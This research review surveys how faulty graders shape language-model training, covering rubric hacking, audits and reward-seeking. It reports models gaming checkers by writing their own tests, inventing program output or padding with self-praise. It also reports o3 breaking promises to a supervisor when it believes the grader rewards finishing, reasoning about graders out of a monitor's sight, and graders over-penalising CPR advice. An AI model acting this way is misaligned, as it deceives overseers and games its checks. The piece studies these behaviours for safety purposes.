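Most of the disagreements came from different interpretations, not oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 passed the reply because it contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories conflicted with the specification's emphasis on factual accuracy. In another case, a model declined to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted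 the refusal under a passage that lets the assistant push back politely, while Claude 4 Sonnet cited an exception for transforming users' own material.

Some passages in the specification conflict. The assistant should assume the user's best intentions but also withhold dangerous information, so it breaks a rule whether it answers or refuses a risky request with a plausible research use. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which fits the passages on accuracy but not the "no topic is off limits" passage. The specification can also be too coarse to separate good replies from poor ones. When a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build tools for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered no alternatives, but all of the replies passed.

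*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tests a weaker requirement, that a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own specification when the developer's own model is the judge. The team tested 16 models on 2,360 prompts covering three specifications. Anthropic's model complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. For Google, the team used DeepMind's rules for Sparrow, which Google may never have used to train Gemini. The team also chose prompts to produce a mix of good and bad replies, so these rates don't measure compliance in ordinary use.

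The most useful example for training is a rule that the judges applied too literally. According to OpenAI's specification, an assistant that notices a dangerous situation should try to prevent imminent harm, but it should also admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. In one test, the judges failed every selected model for explaining how to perform CPR. If those verdicts were used as a reward, a model would learn to withhold instructions that could save a life.

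### Random errors

Once a developer has decided which verdicts are right, they can count a checker's mistakes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what GRPO learns when those mistakes are random. The direction of learning depends on J, the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Training makes right answers more common if J is above zero and less common if it is below.

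The table shows why. The last two columns give the average reward for right and wrong answers, minus the average for all answers.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of answers that are right | Average reward | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 50% | 0.55 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| 70% | 40% | 10% | 0.43 | +0.27 | −0.03 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
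| 40% | 70% | 50% | 0.55 | −0.15 | +0.15 |

In the second row, 84% of the accepted answers are wrong, but training still favours right answers. This is because each right answer is more likely to earn the reward than each wrong one, and GRPO scores answers only against the group's average. In the last row, wrong answers are more likely to earn the reward, so training favours them instead.

Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J stays above zero, random errors change the speed of learning but not the final result. With J at 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with artificially noisy rewards, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

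This reassurance holds only if errors depend solely on whether an answer is right. Real errors often depend on other features of the answer. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between checker errors on answers to the same question, and the errors were related to the form of the answer.

### Errors that a model can learn to cause

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with systematic ones by adding faults to a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table shows accuracy on new sums after training. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6% right and OLMo3-7B got 16.2%.

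| Fault in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80% |
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

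With the "Certainly" fault, the models learned to open with that word and then mostly worked through the sum properly. Once every answer passed, learning stalled. The "python" fault did far more damage because using the word led the models to write a program they couldn't run and make up its output.

J was high at the start of these runs because the checker accepted every right answer and few wrong ones. But it accepted a growing share of wrong answers as the models produced more of whatever triggered these errors. The initial error rate was therefore a poor guide to the outcome. In one test, the team narrowed the range of accepted wrong answers to one side of the true value. This removed some of the checker's errors but made the results worse, probably because the models learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

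The error rate mattered less than how often the model already produced the triggering feature and whether answers with that feature were better or worse than average. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault did not harm it.

Consistently rejecting right answers did much less harm, because a model can often find another way to give the same answer. When the checker rejected everything in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and still got better at arithmetic. OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which made the language detector misclassify them.

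More training therefore averages out random errors if J stays above zero, and it usually gets a model past a format that the checker wrongly rejects. But more training also amplifies false acceptances that depend on something the model can reproduce. Using the perfect checker at one step in ten prevented most of the damage from the milder faults, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step.

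Naturally occurring grader faults may be less dangerous than planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on real test suites that let some faulty programs through. The share of false acceptances did not grow in any of three model families. However, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on a predictable set of tasks, so the average can hide problems on particular tasks.

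### Why the training record can't reveal the problem

A developer can't tell from a rising reward which kind of error the checker is making. Suppose the share of answers that the checker accepts rises from 60% to 80%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 50% to 75%. The reward rises by a third, but answers that are both accepted and right fall from 30% of the total to 20%.

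Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. The larger the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the more training reinforces them, so that share can keep growing. In one of their simulations, accuracy rose along with the reward when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. With 30% wrong at the start, accuracy rose and then fell, and with 50%, it fell throughout.

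There is a proof that no analysis of the training record alone can reliably detect wrong answers that the checker accepted. The checker gives the same rewards whether all the answers it accepts are right or some are wrong, so the record is the same in both cases. A longer record from the same checker doesn't help. Someone has to add information about which answers are right, for example by checking a sample independently.

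### Gaming a rubric

A rubric with many criteria gives a model more to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models then checked the graders' decisions. The table shows how often all three panel models disagreed with the grader on criteria it had just begun to count as met.

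| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most of the apparent progress late in training with the weak grader was false. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the score of the model trained with that grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger grader kept improving. Larger graders also helped in Mu and colleagues' work on rule-based rewards.

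The strong and weak graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They passed a criterion with several parts when the reply met only some of them, credited claims the reply only implied, or accepted a reply that was on roughly the right topic but lacked the specific point.

Using a stronger grader did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. Even with that grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Every criterion in these rubrics had a positive weight, so a model could raise its score by adding material, with no direct penalty for errors.

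Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a grader to see which ones a model would find. They trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus of 0.5 for one irrelevant feature at a time: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight runs. On instruction-following tasks, exploitation began at about step 116 for the words, 301 for the format and 478 for self-praise. The model found a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good replies.

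The bonus for self-praise did the most harm. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. With the bonus for blessings, it scored 43.2, losing most of the benefit of training.

### Faulty checks of honesty and safety

These results help predict how particular faults would affect alignment training. For example, a reference answer may be out of date. Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back to Astana in 2022. If an answer key dates from 2020, the checker always accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one, so J for that question is −1, however accurate the rest of the key is. Under a three-valued reward, "Astana" earns −1 and "I don't know" earns 0, so the model learns to claim ignorance of something it knows. A calibration reward would teach it to state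 low confidence in a true answer.

More training can't average this error out, because the answer key is wrong in the same way each time. The error may affect only that question, but if many entries date from the same year, the model might learn to answer as though it were still that year.

A safety classifier that reacts to tone is harder to spot. Suppose it passes 5% of blunt harmful replies but 70% of those that open with a gentle warning. If only 2% of harmful replies have such a warning at first, the classifier misses about 6% overall, which looks acceptable. If the reward is for safety alone, the model still does better by refusing, because a refusal nearly always passes. But suppose the reward multiplies safety by helpfulness, as in safe-completion training. A fully helpful harmful reply with a warning then earns 0.7 on average, while a refusal whose suggestions score 0.6 for helpfulness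 earns 0.6. Whether the model does better by refusing therefore depends on how much the refusal earns, just as the outcome for the bluffs that Bottman and Oblomkov studied depends on what the honest alternative earns.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model learned to exploit the bonus for blessings on health questions but not on instruction-following tasks, where blessings were rare. Warnings and sympathy are common in replies to sensitive requests, so a model would probably find this flaw early.

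A rubric may also reward a reply for repeating a policy's wording. If a criterion requires the reply to apply the relevant rule, a grader that checks only the general topic may pass any reply that mentions the rule, so the model can earn the reward by quoting the policy, whatever it goes on to do. In the closest experiment, Wang and colleagues gave a bonus for certain words, and the model exploited it on both kinds of task. A rubric that favours length is easier to correct, because the developer can add criteria with negative weights for errors and irrelevant material.

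### Auditing with a stronger checker

Developers often have a more reliable check that costs too much to run on every output. Moya and colleagues tested whether running it on a sample of outputs would be enough. They trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to given rules, with a checker that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were right.

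The team then audited a random quarter of the accepted answers during training. Each update pushed the model away from the wrong answers the audits had found. It also included an adjustment meant to keep the acceptance rate rising as before, so that right answers would replace the wrong ones. Accuracy reached 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, asked which outputs to audit and what reward to give a hack, meaning a wrong output that the ordinary checker accepts. Suppose a group of four outputs contains one hack, with a reward of 1, and three failures, each with a reward of 0. The hack's advantage is +1.73. If an audit lowers its reward to 0, all four rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. Lowering it to −1 changes the advantage to −1.73, which pushes the model away from the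 hack. If three of the four outputs were hacks, each would have an advantage of only +0.58. An audit therefore helps most in a group where few outputs have passed the checker.

Their method audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes. They tested it on programming problems where Qwen3-4B could cheat by supplying its own test function, and the starting model did so in about a quarter of its answers. When they could audit up to a third of the accepted answers, cheating almost disappeared within about ten steps in all three runs. When they audited groups in random order, 36–52% of answers were still hacks at the end, even though this took nearly twice as many audits. The size of the correction mattered just as much. In a version that audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, the final hack rate was 0.04% when hacks received the reversed reward and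 46% when they received only the reward for an ordinary failure.

The same arithmetic can predict whether an audit plan will work. Li and colleagues took a sample of outputs from the model at the start of a run and calculated the total advantage that hacks would receive under the plan. If the total was negative, they predicted that training would suppress hacking. Their predictions were correct in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they recorded predictions in advance. For example, they correctly predicted that auditing 10% of accepted answers would fail and that auditing 20% would succeed. But the size of the total did not show which of two plans was better, and the team did not compare their prediction method with a simpler one. The runs covered two tasks, models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, and only 40 training steps each.

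Random audits can also suppress hacking if each detected hack receives a larger penalty to make up for the missed ones. On a second task, though, the model ended up 6 to 12 points less accurate with this method than when the audits targeted the groups with the fewest passes. This seems to be partly because the updates were more random.

An audit also needs a stronger checker that is nearly always right, since training would push the model towards any of the checker's blind spots. For code, this checker can be a fuller set of tests. For the home-school curriculum, a more capable grader might only replace one reading of the specification with another. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to find passages that need a clearer definition or another example, which would give an auditor something definite to check.

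## Whether models learn the rule or the grader

Suppose auditing has removed every error from a grader, so that a model earns the reward exactly when it follows the rule. A model that always complies may have adopted the rule, or it may have learned to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both kinds of model produce the same outputs and earn the same reward, so the reward can't favour one over the other.

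A model that has learned the rule behaves differently from one that has learned the grader once the grader is absent or rewards something else. For example, an agent's instructions may limit its calls to an outside service. If the agent has learned the rule, it stays within the limit even when nobody reads the log. If it has learned to satisfy the grader, it stays within the limit only while it expects the grader to check, and it exceeds the limit if it comes to believe that the grader rewards only finished jobs. If such an agent believes there is no grader, its good record in training is little help in predicting what it will do.

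Simpler systems have shown the same ambiguity. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level and learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. The paper defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a language model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

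Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model can have a narrow habit of skipping difficult tests without ever considering the grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave impeccably as long as good behaviour is rewarded. The distinction between learning the rule and learning the grader is also a simplification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that focusing on AI systems that care about reward in particular leaves out similar motives that are at least as plausible.

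If a developer catches a reward-seeking model misbehaving and trains against the misbehaviour, the model may learn only that graders penalise that behaviour in that setting. Its scores on alignment tests would then improve because it has learned what graders penalise, and the developer couldn't tell from the scores whether it had also learned the rule.

### Training against covert actions

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, applied deliberative alignment to covert actions, meaning actions that an agent hides from the people it works for. Their study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, addresses Mowshowitz's worry about deception more directly than the content-policy experiments do.

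Højmark and colleagues, some of whom worked on that study, report preliminary evidence that the training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. One would expect this if the model had partly learned where covert actions get penalised. But a model that is more aware of its graders may also differ in other ways, such as how much RL it has already had.

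Some models reason about graders without being told to. One prompt asked a late training version of o3 for a random odd number, but also included a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4. In tests designed to reveal this tendency, two training versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Because the actions were more common than the reasoning, a monitor that reads only the chain of thought would probably miss some cases.

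Evidence from the models' internal activations supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of these activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. With Claude Fable 5, steering the activations away from the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This suggests that awareness of a grader can affect what a model does, though being aware of a grader is not the same as pursuing its approval.

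The obvious test is to tell a model in the prompt that the grader and the user want different things, and see which it follows. But a capable model may recognise the test. In one transcript, a model appeared loyal to users, but its reasoning was clearly reward-seeking. It sided with them because it expected graders to reward that choice.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the model's beliefs through fine-tuning. They used a language model to write thousands of news articles, memos and other documents that described a fictional world as fact, then trained the tested model on them. The documents described what the grader and other parties preferred, but not how AI systems responded, so the model had no example to imitate.

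Teaching one preference at a time gave ambiguous results. If the documents say that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) to explicit loops, a model that then writes more comprehensions may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership started using comprehensions after learning that a fictional EU law required them, because it concluded that the leadership would endorse the law.

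The team therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite conflicts. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. In a shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers define the grader gap as

rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate of comprehensions when users prefer them

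If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with users has a negative gap.

To validate the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps matched what each version had learned. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, since the original model favoured the grader and training had moved it only part of the way towards users. A change in the gap is therefore better evidence than its value for a single model.

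They then took four versions of o3 from different stages of one RL run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of conflict. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, the fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest version to the latest against all three other authorities. Gaps within pairs that excluded the grader changed comparatively little.

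The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a test called Broken Promises, but mixed on ethical dilemmas and longer programming exercises. It might have occurred only because later versions learned the documents better. The flat results for the other pairs don't fully exclude this, because a gap near zero could stay near zero however well the model learned the documents. The team examined this and several other explanations separately and found none that adequately accounted for the rise.

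### When honesty depends on the grader

Coding style is not a moral matter, so the researchers repeated the method with honesty. In Broken Promises, an agent must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can complete its task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who demand honesty. The other set swapped the two goals. The table shows how often the agent broke its promise.

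| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise in most attempts before it learned from any documents. Learning from documents in which OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty but the grader rewarded finishing the task barely changed this. When the documents instead described leadership as wanting the task finished and the grader as rewarding honesty, the broken promises almost disappeared. The model could evidently keep its promise, and whether it did depended largely on what it believed about the grader.

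For the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that any documents about promises make honesty more salient. This is another reason to compare the two conditions with each other rather than with the untouched model.

In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership treated a broken commitment as a failure even if the agent finished the task. It considered whether this environment was testing for that, decided that the grader probably just ran unit tests, and concluded that an honest admission of failure would score badly. It then made the promise and broke it. The model could state the rule but used it as a clue to what the grader might check. The researchers picked this transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

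In a second test, an agent faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. Beliefs about the grader again had a small effect on the early version and a large effect on the late version.

The gap was also larger in two open models that Redwood Research had separately trained to hack their rewards. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5 it was 15 points, compared with 2. Training a model to exploit one kind of check may make it more responsive to graders in general, though the size of the effect differed greatly between the two models.

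These are substantial effects, but the o3 results all come from a single RL run without safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 would behave. In December 2026, the blogger vigji tried to replicate the result in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, but the effect did not appear. The test used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after RLVR. Reward-seeking may require more RL than Olmo had, or a more capable model, and it may also depend on the kinds of tasks used in training.

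### How an unrewarded trait spreads

The measurements show that the tendency grew in o3 but not what caused it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, offer a general account of how training can spread a trait that the reward doesn't mention. They use the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that anyone can read off the text of an output, the equation is

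change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the output's score for the trait, and ω (omega) is the factor by which a training step multiplies the output's probability. The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait tend to become more likely.

Suppose a model writes ten answers and six are right. Four of the right answers and one of the wrong ones agree with a hint from the user, so agreement is 50%. A training step then multiplies the probability of right answers by 1.2 and of wrong ones by 0.7. Agreement rises to (4 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.7) / 10, or 55%, although the reward did not depend on the hint. If three right answers and two wrong ones had agreed with the hint, agreement would have stayed at 50%.

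Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints from a user, and rewarded it only for correct answers. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. In runs where they were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. With four options, a hint that is right half the time beats a random guess, so a very small model that struggles with arithmetic could earn more reward by following the hint.

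The checker in this experiment made no mistakes, yet the model learned to defer to the user. The formula also tracked the change closely, but this is unsurprising because the equation is exact by construction. Since ω can be calculated only by comparing the model before and after a step, the formula can show which traits a step has spread, but it can't forecast a whole run without a theory of what the next steps will reinforce.

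### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Reward-seeking is one such strategy, because working out what the grader rewards can help with almost any task.

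As a simplified example, suppose a model can succeed either through a habit that suits one kind of task or by reasoning about the grader. The habit starts out 100 times as common as the reasoning, and each step that uses either approach makes that approach 1% more common relative to everything else. After 1,000 steps on that one kind of task, both have grown by a factor of about 21,000, so the habit is still 100 times as common.

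If the same 1,000 steps are instead divided among 100 kinds of task, each with its own habit, each habit gets only ten steps and grows by about 10%. Reasoning about the grader still gets all 1,000 steps and grows by a factor of about 21,000, provided that what the model learns on one task carries over to the others. It ends up roughly 190 times as common as any one habit.

An earlier mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to a similar conclusion. In that model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate if training is varied enough. The boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

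The mechanism depends heavily on how much learning carries over between tasks, which varies between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, found that a tendency to hack spread much more readily across problems in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. When little carries over, varying the tasks gives a general strategy less of an advantage.

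Apollo Research reports that the framework held up in tests across several RL pipelines and models. But a framework can correctly describe the pressures in each run without showing that variety leads real models to seek reward. The o3 experiment doesn't settle this either, because it compared earlier and later stages of one run. It therefore tested the effect of more training rather than more varied training of the same length.

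### Whether variety could favour honesty instead

Honesty, like reward-seeking, is a strategy that applies to many tasks. An agent can report accurately what it did whether it repairs software, books flights or answers medical questions. Training on varied tasks favours general strategies that earn reward, whether they are good or bad. If accurate reports are rewarded on every task, this variety helps honesty in the same way it helps reward-seeking.

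*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that training determines a model's actions more tightly than its motives. This creates a risk, but it also means developers might be able to preserve good motives even in environments that reward greedy or harmful behaviour.

The benefits of OpenAI's trait training fit this hopeful view, and others have partly reproduced them. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps and found that it improved in fields left out of the training, on alignment tests and under hostile persona prompts. They got much weaker results with two other models, and suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models or that newer models had less room to improve. GPT-OSS models are also the ones in which EleutherAI found that hacking spread easily, so both good and bad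 training may have more effect on models that generalise readily.

None of these improvements shows whether a model has become honest or better at anticipating graders, because the tests had graders too.

Reward-seeking has an advantage over honesty wherever the checker makes mistakes. If the checker rewards a false claim in 5 of 100 kinds of task, an honest model earns the full reward in 95 of them, while a model that correctly anticipates the checker earns it in all 100. When the checker is always right, that advantage disappears, and the strategy a model starts with matters more. Honesty may be the more common strategy at the start, and a model that tries to anticipate its grader can guess wrong. Accurate checks can't reveal a model's motives, but they remove one pressure towards reward-seeking.

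An experiment could distinguish between the two predictions by combining varied training with contrastive beliefs about the grader. Researchers would train copies of one model on either a few kinds of task or many, using the same amount of computing power and checks that always reward honesty. They would then teach each copy either that its grader rewards honesty or that it rewards finishing the task, and test it on unfamiliar tasks where honesty conflicts with finishing.

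Suppose that every copy is honest 97% of the time before learning from any documents. If varied training has spread honesty, a copy trained on many kinds of task might still be honest 92% of the time after learning from the documents that the grader rewards finishing. If varied training has spread reward-seeking, that figure might fall to 30%. The copies trained on few kinds of task would show how much of the difference comes from variety. The researchers would also need to check that all copies had learned the documents equally well, and to repeat the work with a model in which traits spread less easily than in GPT-OSS.

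As a first test, OpenAI could measure the grader gap in its two trait-trained models, one trained on all fields and the other on health alone, and in the baseline without trait training. Comparing the three would give an early indication of whether broader training in good conduct makes that conduct less dependent on a grader.
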